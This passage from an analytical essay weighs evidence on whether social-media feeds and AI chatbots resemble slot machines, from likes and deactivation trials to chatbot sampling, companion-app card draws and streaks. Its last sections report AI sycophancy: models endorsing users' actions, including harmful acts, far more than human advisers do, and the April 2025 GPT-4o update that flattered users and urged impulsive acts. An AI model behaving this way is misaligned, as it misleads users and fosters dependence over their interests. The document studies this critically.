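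Researchers often say that platforms use the same reward schedule as slot machines. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* compares constantly updated feeds to random-ratio schedules. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recounts that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that behaviourist research on such schedules had inspired its algorithms. His statement is evidence of one company's intentions. More generally, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use a variable-ratio schedule, and that the design records needed to settle the matter are not public.

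The way feeds are ranked is a reason to doubt that uncertainty is their main attraction. A ranking algorithm is designed to predict what each user will enjoy, and the more accurate it is, the more often the user enjoys the next item. If uncertainty were the main attraction, improving the ranking beyond a certain point would make the feed less compelling.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Posting is the easiest of these activities to study, because posts and likes leave a public record. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) treated posting like a rat's lever press. A user can post at any time, each post earns some likes, and the user has to settle how long to wait between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing likes that another post would have earned. The model combines these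 costs in one equation:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

R is the number of likes a post receives, and τ is the wait before posting. C is how much this user minds the effort of posting, and R̄ is the user's running estimate of average net reward. The result, δ, is a prediction error, which updates the estimate much as in the earlier learning rule: R̄ ← R̄ + αδ. If R and R̄ are held fixed, δ is largest when τ = √(C/R̄), so a fourfold rise in R̄ halves the best wait.

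The model predicts that people post sooner when their recent posts have received more likes. It does not predict that they post sooner when likes are less predictable, because the best wait between posts depends on the average reward, not on how widely likes vary around it. Suppose one user gets exactly 50 likes on every post and another gets between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. Once both have learned what to expect on average, they should post about equally often. The theory behind the model also predicts faster responses to richer rewards on both ratio and interval schedules, so a good fit isn't evidence of which schedule a platform resembles.

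Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over a million posts by more than 4,000 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. Instagram users waited about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) less between posts when their estimated average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8 and 18 per cent. One group of users hardly responded to likes.

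These records cannot rule out other causes. Someone on an exciting holiday may have more to post and also take better photos, which earn more likes. Lindström's team therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the experimenters controlled them. In one half of the session each post received between 0 and 9 likes, and in the other half between 10 and 19. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

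Likes do affect behaviour, but the effect was modest, given that the average number of likes more than tripled, from 4.5 to 14.5. The experiment did not test unpredictability, because the number of likes varied over an equally wide range in both halves. People posted faster in the half with more likes, which was, if anything, closer to continuous reinforcement. Every post in that half received at least 10 likes, while about one post in ten in the other half received none. To isolate unpredictability, an experimenter could give some people exactly 10 likes on every post and others between 0 and 20.

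Brain research on likes has also mostly looked at how many a post gets. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes a study in which adolescents saw photographs on a simulated Instagram. The nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was more active when a photograph had many likes than when it had few.

The effect of likes varied between samples in a much larger data set. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, analysed over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three separate samples to test whether people posted more the day after getting more likes than usual. In the largest sample they did, but only slightly. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) in likes went with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in posts. In the second sample, the average effect was too small to distinguish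 from zero once the researchers allowed for how much people had posted the day before. In the third, people posted slightly less after a day with more likes, perhaps because those users generally received few likes.

In all three samples, likes had a more positive effect on posting among people with depression or more severe depressive symptoms, though the differences were again small. Mirea and colleagues suggest that such people may seek more feedback, or may use likes to make up for a lack of company offline. Alternatively, depending on likes may make depression worse. The study measured symptoms only once, so it cannot show which came first.

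Heavy users may eventually care little about likes. Wachtel's *Social media's addictive loop compels users to share mindlessly* describes research at the University of Southern California in which frequent posters became less sensitive to likes and comments as posting became automatic. Psychologists call this a habit, a response triggered by familiar surroundings or cues, largely regardless of the reward. There is a hint of the same pattern in Mirea's third sample, where people with more compulsive symptoms tended to post at a steadier rate from day to day, but likes did not have a clearly stronger effect on them. The link with steady posting disappeared under stricter statistical controls, so it needs confirmation.

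### Changing how likes and notifications arrive

Researchers can test the slot-machine account more directly by changing how rewards arrive. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive phone notifications as usual, in batches at predictable times, or not at all. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none gained few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

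Batching made notifications more predictable, and people felt more in control, which fits the slot-machine account. But batching also reduced the number of interruptions, which could have produced the same benefits. The anxiety of the group without notifications suggests that people also check their phones to relieve the worry that they have missed something. This is negative reinforcement, and it works even when they find nothing new, because that can be reassuring.

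Hiding likes is a weaker test of how unpredictable rewards affect use. In 2019 Instagram began hiding the like counts on other people's posts from some users. They could still see the counts on their own posts, so the reward for posting was as unpredictable as before. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2021 that the change had affected people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company had expected.

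### Paying people to cut back

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much of people's use goes against their own wishes, which none of the studies above did. In their 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers counted all of these as social media.

The researchers looked for two things that economists associate with addiction. One is habit formation, where using something more today leads a person to use it more in future. To measure it, they offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them for 12 minutes a day less.

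The other is a self-control problem, in which people plan to use something less but don't. To measure this, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits that took effect the next day and blocked an app once it reached its limit. The feature was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A person who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts them. The researchers had guided people through setting the limits, so an unprompted setting in a phone menu would probably have had less effect.

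Allcott and colleagues then used these results in an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 31 per cent less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. In their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), they also report that people seem to pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

The 31 per cent is an estimate of unwanted use, which is broader than compulsive use. If someone means to spend an hour on Instagram and spends 80 minutes, the estimate includes the extra 20 minutes even if they do no harm. The response to the payments also suggests that many participants could cut back when they had a reason to, since they reduced their use by 56 minutes a day for only about $2.33. That does not rule out addiction, because payments can also help people use less of an addictive drug.

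The experiment does not identify the cause of the unwanted use either. The researchers never varied how predictable the apps' rewards were. People may also keep using the apps partly because others do. Allcott and colleagues cite research suggesting that many people would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because everyone else is there. Such a person could dislike the feed, care little about likes and still find the platform hard to leave.

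The estimate may be out of date. The experiment took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people spent more time on screens, although surveys suggested that this had not much changed how they felt about their phone use. It also came before short videos spread across most platforms, and these may be harder to stop watching than the feeds of 2020.

### Effects on wellbeing

Most research on social media and wellbeing compares heavy users with light users. Heavy use may make people unhappy, but unhappy people may also turn to social media more. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to stay off social media.

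*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which took place before the 2020 American election and involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for only the first week. At the end, everyone rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

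Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. For comparison, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

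People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps, which complicates these results. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only about 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved essentially all of their Instagram time to other apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of mostly replacing one platform with others, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. If those apps affect mood in similar ways, the result understates the effect of giving up all of them.

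Other experiments have found small average benefits. In the 2020 payment experiment, people paid to cut back improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a broad measure of wellbeing. Most of this came from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. An earlier trial of four weeks without Facebook also found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations.

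In the 2025 study, Allcott and colleagues also analysed their own data with the usual non-experimental methods. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a good reason to give randomised trials more weight than even a large number of surveys, although the trials have so far lasted only weeks and mostly involved adults.

### Habit or addiction

The case against calling heavy social-media use an addiction rests partly on these small averages and partly on the questionnaires used to diagnose it. Andrade and Viñán-Ludeña (2025), in *Mapping research on ICT addiction*, trace the first such questionnaire to a scale for Facebook with three questions on each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. A shorter successor, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one question for each of six symptoms. People answer each question from 1 ("never") to 5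 ("very often"), and a total of 19 or more out of 30 counts as problematic use.

A person can score 19 without any loss of control. Someone who very often thinks about social media, very often wants to use it more, and very often uses it to forget their problems gets 15 points. They get 2 more for rarely feeling restless without it, 1 for never having failed to cut down, and 1 for never having let it harm their work or studies.

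How common problems with social media appear to be depends heavily on which symptom is measured. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, Henzel and Håkansson (2021) surveyed 2,002 people in Sweden and found that 5.0 per cent scored 19 or more. About 18 per cent often thought about social media or planned what to do there, but only 4.9 per cent had often tried and failed to cut down, and 3.8 per cent said that it often harmed their work or studies. In the studies Henzel and Håkansson cite, estimates of problematic use range from 1.6 per cent in Nigeria to 34 per cent in China, partly because researchers used different definitions and studied different groups.

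Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for signs of addiction in behaviour instead. They repeatedly offered people time on an app in return for effort, and used the choices to estimate wanting, defined as a person's general readiness to accept such offers. In the first experiment, 95 young adults showed no clear difference in wanting between TikTok and Netflix. They liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok. But in Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, the gap opens because wanting grows, and wanting was not clearly higher for TikTok.

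The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. The researchers sometimes made TikTok less enjoyable by removing its colour and sound. Addicted drug users tend to keep seeking a drug even after it becomes less rewarding, so if TikTok addiction works the same way, the change should have affected the people who felt addicted less than the others. The only difference was weak and in the opposite direction. None of the behavioural measures correlated with people's scores on the Bergen scale.

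These results count against a close likeness to drug addiction, but the test has weaknesses. People liked the grey, silent TikTok far less, yet across the whole sample their estimated wanting did not fall, so the measure may reflect willingness to do the task more than desire for TikTok. Netflix is also a demanding comparison because it too tries to keep people watching. Gunschera and colleagues stress that people's sense of having lost control is real and deserves help even if the underlying process differs from drug addiction.

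The main reply to this case is that the average effect is small because most users are barely affected, while a minority are badly affected. If leaving Facebook improved the emotional state of one user in ten by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for anyone else, the average improvement would be 0.06, which is what the trial found. The payment experiment did find large differences between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In the Instagram trial, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

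The deactivation trials found no significant difference in benefit between people above and below the median in use, or between those above and below the median in emotional state. These comparisons could still have missed a badly affected minority among heavy users or people who were already unhappy, because splitting a sample in half is a crude way to find a small group. If one person in twenty were badly affected, that group would make up at most a tenth of either half. People who would have found it hardest to stop may also never have enrolled, since fewer than one per cent of those invited completed the trial and only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could take part.

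## Where unpredictable rewards occur in chatbots

A chatbot usually replies differently when a user sends the same message twice. Writers who compare chatbots to slot machines start from this fact. But the replies may differ only in wording, whereas a slot machine varies what the player wins.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

The language model behind a chatbot writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

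pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the reply and starts again. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate has a 67 per cent chance. At 0.5 its chance rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 51 per cent.

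Small chances of a different word add up over a whole reply. If a chatbot had a 90 per cent chance of choosing the most likely token at every step, it would do so throughout a 50-token reply only about once in 200 tries.

The reward from a chatbot is unpredictable when the user can't predict how satisfying the next reply will be. Random sampling alone doesn't cause this. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia ten times may get ten different sentences, but if they all name Canberra, the user gets the same information each time. Rewards can also be unpredictable without random sampling. A chatbot that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would still surprise a user who kept asking new questions and couldn't tell which ones it would handle well.

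In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) nevertheless treat random replies as a possible source of "variable rewards". Variable rewards are one of the 37 dark patterns they list, which are design choices that steer users against their own interests or intentions. They suggest that a developer could make replies more random to increase users' dopamine response and keep them engaged.

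They name no company that has done this. They built the list by taking dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in other products and asking how each might appear in a chatbot, so an entry need not mean that any chatbot uses the pattern. The suggestion also has a drawback for developers, because a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and beyond some point this makes replies worse as well as more varied. Past that point, a developer would gain users only if unpredictability attracts them more than quality does.

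### The slot-machine argument

Joshi and colleagues take the dopamine claim from the paper by M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon mentioned at the start. In 2025, Shen and Yoon examined the interfaces of Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika, and compared their findings with earlier research on addiction. Iyer lists four patterns they considered potentially addictive: unpredictable replies, how replies appear on screen, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable language.

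Five of the eight chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, displayed replies word by word, while Gemini and Copilot made the text fade in. Shen and Yoon liken this moving text to a slot machine's graphics, which are cues that a reward may be coming. The comparison is fairly loose, because a slot machine determines the result before its reels spin, whereas a chatbot can show words as the model produces them. The text also moves the same way before bad answers as before good ones. If it does excite users, this could be because a good answer nearly always follows, since cues for likely rewards evoke larger dopamine bursts than cues for unlikely ones.

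The slot machine comparison also fits notifications poorly. Character.AI introduced characters that can start a conversation, with an email to alert the user. Shen and Yoon suggest that people may take this as a sign that the chatbot cares about them. The user can't predict when such a message will come. Unlike on a ratio schedule, though, sending more messages doesn't necessarily bring it sooner.

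Shen and Yoon found that ChatGPT often agreed with users whether or not they were right, and that Replika used language that made people feel heard. A chatbot that does this almost every time comes close to continuous reinforcement, the opposite of unpredictable reward. A chatbot could provide both kinds of reward if the quality of its information varied while its warmth stayed constant, but they are different explanations of why someone comes back.

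The slot-machine argument concerns only the unpredictable replies. It has three premises:

1. The replies that a user gets vary unpredictably in how rewarding they are.
2. Unpredictable rewards increase the release of dopamine.
3. This extra dopamine leads people to use chatbots compulsively.

There is little evidence that chatbot replies vary in the way intermittent reinforcement requires, which is from one try to the next for the same person. Iyer's summary describes a difference between users, some of whom may be happy with a response while others are not. Listeners can disagree about a song in the same way, but those who love it still know what they will get when they play it. Inspecting interfaces cannot show how often any one user is disappointed. The premise is still plausible, because most people who use chatbots for difficult work have had both excellent and useless answers.

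Shen and Yoon inferred the effect on dopamine from earlier research and did not measure it in chatbot users. The animal studies described earlier only partly support this inference, and the animals in them were working or waiting for food and juice. A clever reply from a chatbot may affect a person's brain in the same way, but that is an assumption.

The claim that dopamine leads to compulsion has the least support, since unpredictable rewards such as those of fishing seldom produce compulsion. A later study by Shen, Yoon and three colleagues, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), suggests a rival explanation. It links users' dependence to getting exactly what they want with very little effort, which sounds more like a predictable reward than an unpredictable one.

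### Asking for another reply

The argument is more convincing for particular uses of a chatbot than for chatbots in general. Regenerating a reply is probably the closest match to playing a slot machine. ChatGPT has long let users request a new answer to the same prompt, and Character.AI has let them swipe through alternatives. Each new reply is sampled from the same probability distribution. If every reply has the same chance p of satisfying the user, the rewards follow a random-ratio schedule, and the user needs 1/p tries on average.

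The value of p depends heavily on the user's standards. Someone who is satisfied with 95 per cent of replies needs about 1.05 tries per success on average, and has about a one in three million chance of still being dissatisfied after five tries. For someone who is satisfied with only 30 per cent, the average is about 3.3 tries and the chance is 17 per cent. Both could be using the same chatbot with the same prompt, one to get a usable email and the other to get a scene as good as a favourite novelist's. The first user is on something very close to continuous reinforcement and the second is on an intermittent schedule, so it makes little sense to ask which schedule the chatbot itself uses.

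Real chatbots also differ from slot machines because repeated failures make success on the next try less likely, whereas losing spins don't change the odds of the next one. Suppose that the model gives acceptable replies 60 per cent of the time to half of a user's prompts, and that the other half ask for something it cannot do. Overall, the first reply is acceptable 30 per cent of the time, as before. But after three failures on the same prompt, there is a 94 per cent chance that the model cannot do what it asks, and the chance that the next try will succeed has fallen below 4 per cent. The user then has a good reason to give up or rewrite the prompt.

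Rewriting the prompt often helps, because a user who explains the task better can improve the odds of a good response. A gambler's sense of control over the reels, by contrast, is an illusion. Regenerating a response from the same prompt takes no skill.

Some users keep generating replies after getting an acceptable one because they want one better than any they have seen so far. If quality varies at random from reply to reply, the chance that the next one will be the best yet is 1/(n + 1) after n replies, which is one in ten after nine replies and one in a hundred after ninety-nine. Successes become rarer, but the next reply could always be one. This resembles the sparse reward schedules on which some pigeons pecked thousands of times, except that the user creates the schedule by counting only a new best reply as a success. If earlier replies remain available, the user loses only the time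 spent reading a bad one.

### Pictures and programs

A failed try can cost more when the user wants a picture. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps with customisable AI companions: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they created an account on each and tried its features before and after paying. The pictures they generated appeared to be of lower quality than those the apps displayed. One from Nomi had a badly formed hand, and Replika and HiWaifu sometimes returned an unclear error message.

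Image generation is often a paid feature. If an app charges 10 credits a picture and the user likes 30 per cent of the results, each picture they like costs about 33 credits on average, and about one time in six they will spend 50 credits without getting a picture they like. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, because Rauh and colleagues did not measure how often the pictures were good. Paying for pictures this way is much closer to betting than regenerating a free paragraph. All five apps also use their own virtual currency, which makes it harder to keep track of real spending and can leave users with an awkward number of leftover credits that tempts them to come back.

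A coding agent is a chatbot that can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again by itself. On a hard task the user may not know whether the agent will succeed, and a working program can be worth much more than a well-written paragraph. If the user pays for the amount of computing used, a failed attempt costs money, and they may order another partly to avoid wasting what they have already spent, which resembles chasing losses in gambling.

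But a long attempt can take minutes or hours, which leaves the user time to reconsider. Failures are also useful. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may feel like a near miss, but it is usually closer to working than one that passes none, and the error message often shows what to fix. Success ends the task, though the user might immediately start another project, and it would be hard to tell from the outside whether that was compulsion or enthusiasm after a success.

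### Characters that remember and forget

In conversations with a companion chatbot, the reward might be a joke, a turn in a story, or a moment when the character refers back to something the user said. KrASIA's 2024 article *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier but risks loom* gives an example from Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax. One of its product managers told a character about wanting to visit Iceland before the end of the year. In a later chat about holidays, the character asked whether the trip had happened.

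A question like that is rewarding partly because the user did not expect it. But the manager's point in telling the story was that characters seem to understand people better the longer they use the app. On that account, users are attracted by a relationship that steadily improves, and those who notice the improvement can predict more of it.

Companion chatbots also disappoint people. ChoZan's *AI Roleplay Chat*, a consultancy's account of MiniMax's business, describes a "memory wall", where a character forgets earlier conversations, which can suddenly break the user's sense of a bond. In an app-store review collected by Rauh and colleagues, a user complained that HiWaifu "lost track of the conversation". The researchers saw similar faults themselves, including a character that wrote lines as if it were the user.

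The consultancy ChoZan treats such faults as a threat to keeping users. This suggests that occasional disappointment doesn't strengthen people's attachment, since companies would otherwise have little reason to fix the faults. It is weak evidence, because ChoZan offers an opinion without measurements, and gamblers complain about losing while they continue to play. A better test would compare how much people used an app in the days before and after a character forgot something important.

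### Card draws, levels and streaks

Some companion apps add games of chance to the conversation. In Linky, users can spend virtual currency to draw random cards of varying rarity, a system called gacha that works much like a loot box. Linky also has a game centre with small slot-machine games. KrASIA reported in 2024 that Talkie had sold draws of companion cards, and ChoZan's more recent account still includes card draws among the features that bring users back each day. MiniMax's stock-market listing document lists token-based in-app purchases as a source of revenue, though these could cover much more than cards.

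Other features reward people for regular or frequent use. The xAI chatbot Grok has animated companions with relationship levels that rise as the user spends time talking to them and does things they "like", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Users can also unlock clothing for the companion by keeping up streaks of use. Social Media Today reported when the feature launched that users had to reach a certain level before a companion would enter its sexual mode.

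The table combines these accounts with the walk-throughs by Rauh and colleagues. A dash means that none of these sources mentions the feature, but the app may still have it.

| Product | Random draws | Relationship levels | Daily rewards or streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | Cards and slot-machine games | Yes | Daily reward |
| Talkie | Cards | – | – |
| Paradot | – | Yes | Daily reward |
| Replika | – | Yes | Daily reward and streaks |
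| Grok companions | – | Yes | Streaks |
| HiWaifu | – | – | – |
| Nomi | None | None | – |

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, says Grok borrowed such features from social media, mobile games and online gambling. The gambling comparison fits Linky's card draws much better than it fits streaks, because a user keeping up a streak knows what to do and roughly when the reward will come. Replika, for instance, shows users a week of logins to complete. People may keep a streak going to avoid losing their progress, which is closer to negative reinforcement than to gambling.

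Daily rewards also give people a reason to open an app but no reason to stay. Rauh and colleagues found that users earned the currency on their first visit of the day, so a second hour of conversation would not earn it again. Some people will stay to chat anyway. Linky also put its daily rewards on the subscription page, where users would see the prices each time they collected one.

Levels can work like a fixed-ratio schedule. If every level requires the same number of messages, the user can work out when the next one will arrive. The pigeons tended to pause after each reward on such a schedule, so a new level might be a convenient place to stop. But users may not know the rules, so a reward that follows a simple rule in the software can still surprise them. Rauh and colleagues saw Paradot raise the level suddenly without explaining why.

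Joshi and colleagues are concerned that streaks and similar features can use people's enjoyment of play to keep them on a chatbot for longer than they intended. They do not regard game features as harmful in themselves, but want users to be able to switch them off. Neither they nor Rauh's team tested how users respond to these features. A companion app can attract many users without them. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, but was among the five apps that Rauh and colleagues chose for their large numbers of users.

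Some chatbot content is locked until the user pays. Joshi and colleagues describe a Replika user who received blurred "romantic selfies" and could not view them without upgrading. Payment in such a case is certain to remove the blur, so the user is not betting on whether a picture will appear. But they do not know what it looks like, and curiosity may be enough to make them pay.

### Chatbots beside slot machines and feeds

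The next table compares the four kinds of product. The entries for chatbots are mostly judgements, because nobody has measured how often a typical user finds a reply rewarding.

| | Slot machine | Social-media feed | General-purpose assistant | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward | Low: 14% real wins on the simulated machine described earlier | Depends on the ranking and the user's taste | High for easy tasks, lower for hard ones or demanding users | Probably high for warmth, lower for a particular scene |
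| Speed | One play every few seconds | One item every few seconds or minutes | Seconds for a reply, up to hours for an agent's task | Seconds for a reply |
| Cost per try | A bet | Time and exposure to adverts | Writing a message, sometimes a usage fee | Writing a message, sometimes virtual currency |
| User control | None over the result | Some, by following accounts or skipping items | Considerable, through the prompt | Considerable, through the prompt and the character's design |
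| Losses | Money, on most plays | Mainly time | Time, fees, harm from wrong answers | Time, money for extras, distress if the character changes |
| Stopping points | None until the money or time runs out | None in an endless feed | The end of the task, or a message limit | Few, as the conversation can always continue |
| Social meaning | Little | News and approval from other people | Usually slight | Central |

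Chatbots and slot machines differ in speed more than the table suggests. If someone takes 20 seconds to write a message and 10 to read the reply, they complete 120 exchanges an hour, compared with up to 720 spins on a slot machine. They also have to think of something to write each time. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about autoplay, which keeps a video feed going while the viewer does nothing. Regenerating and swiping remove most of the effort of writing, which is another reason they resemble gambling more than ordinary conversation does.

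An assistant gives users a fairly clear stopping point when they have a definite task. Someone who wanted a letter has no obvious reason to continue once the letter is good. Message limits also impose a break, which users can remove by paying. ChatGPT has shown users how many messages they have left with its better model and invited them to upgrade to continue, which Joshi and colleagues classify as sales pressure. A companion chatbot has no equivalent of the finished letter, because someone who wants company will still want it after a good reply, perhaps even more than before.

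Losses may be the most important difference between chatbots and gambling. A gambler can keep betting to win back lost money, but someone who gets a disappointing paragraph from a free chatbot has no money to win back. Paid pictures, card draws and failed coding attempts are more like gambling, so the comparison is strongest where the user pays for each try without knowing how it will turn out.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

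No published experiment appears to have varied the unpredictability of a chatbot's rewards while keeping their average value the same. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They could give one group a chatbot whose replies users rate at about 7 out of 10 nearly every time, and give a second group one whose ratings are a random mix of 9s and 5s that also averages 7. If unpredictability draws people back to a chatbot, the second group should find it harder to cut down their use.

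A third group could get replies rated 9 every time. If the strong form of the slot-machine claim is right, people who get the mixture should have more trouble cutting down than this group, even though this group's chatbot is consistently better. If reliable satisfaction matters more, the third group should have the most trouble.

Counting messages would not show whether use is compulsive. A user who accepts 30 per cent of replies sends about three times as many requests for each reply they accept as one who accepts 95 per cent, simply because they need more tries. Researchers would have to recruit people who wanted to use the chatbot less and record how often they went back to it against their own plans.

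## Constant agreement and comfort as a reward

A chatbot that pleased its users every time would lack the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine, but people might still find it hard to give up. They may return because they can rely on a warm and approving reply. In the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) contrasts the unpredictable feedback of social media with the guaranteed, immediate responses of a chatbot. Vasiliu also lists variable reinforcement among the possible causes of excessive chatbot use, and so doesn't choose between the two explanations. The explanation based on reliable approval also requires that users usually like the replies, because a guaranteed reply isn't necessarily rewarding.

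### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is accurate or good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. When people asked for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, while the models appear to have averaged 48 points higher, at about 87 per cent. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

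The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so counting only explicit verdicts may understate how supportive a chatbot feels.

Approval is therefore frequent but not constant. Because the 51 per cent is an average over many models and posts, it does not show whether someone who has behaved badly would get approval at random, which would be intermittent reinforcement. With one model, users might reliably get approval for forgetting a birthday and disapproval for stealing, and regular users would soon learn what to expect.

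The figures are also becoming dated. The tests reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues took place between March and August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may agree with users more or less often.

### What a reliable reward should do

New users of a warm chatbot will probably soon learn to expect its approval, because it comes nearly every time. The approval will then no longer surprise them. If they resemble the monkeys in the juice experiments, their dopamine burst will come when they see the app's icon rather than when they receive the approval.

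Steady rewards should also lead to satiation, meaning that a reward loses value as someone gets more of it. Just as a pigeon stops pecking once it has eaten enough grain, a user who has heard enough praise should stop using the chatbot. The evidence only partly supports this. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that a warm chatbot lost some of its appeal over four weeks, while people's sadness at parting from it grew.

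Extinction should also be fast. Someone used to near-constant approval who suddenly meets coldness or refusals has good reason to conclude that something has changed, and should soon stop using the chatbot. But a person can notice that the approval is gone and still want it back. The learning rule described earlier cannot represent this desire because it tracks only how much reward to expect.

### How training can teach a chatbot to agree

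A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it so that people prefer its replies. In a common method, human raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every reply a score. It typically assumes that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

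P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Tuning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model.

Tuning can greatly amplify a slight bias among the raters. Suppose they choose an agreeable reply over an equally accurate but blunter one 55 per cent of the time. The formula turns that into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the original model wrote both kinds of reply equally often, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeable one by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the chatbot ends up agreeable 88 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98 per cent. Real training is more complicated, because the score also reflects accuracy and other qualities, and developers can add signals that discourage flattery.

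### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term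 feedback. Both explanations fit the way a small preference can grow in training, but they come from the company, which gave no measurements to support them.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch looked good, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. People's immediate liking was thus a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. The update lasted only a few days, so the episode can't show whether they would have tired of so much agreement, as satiation predicts.

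### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants chatted live for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

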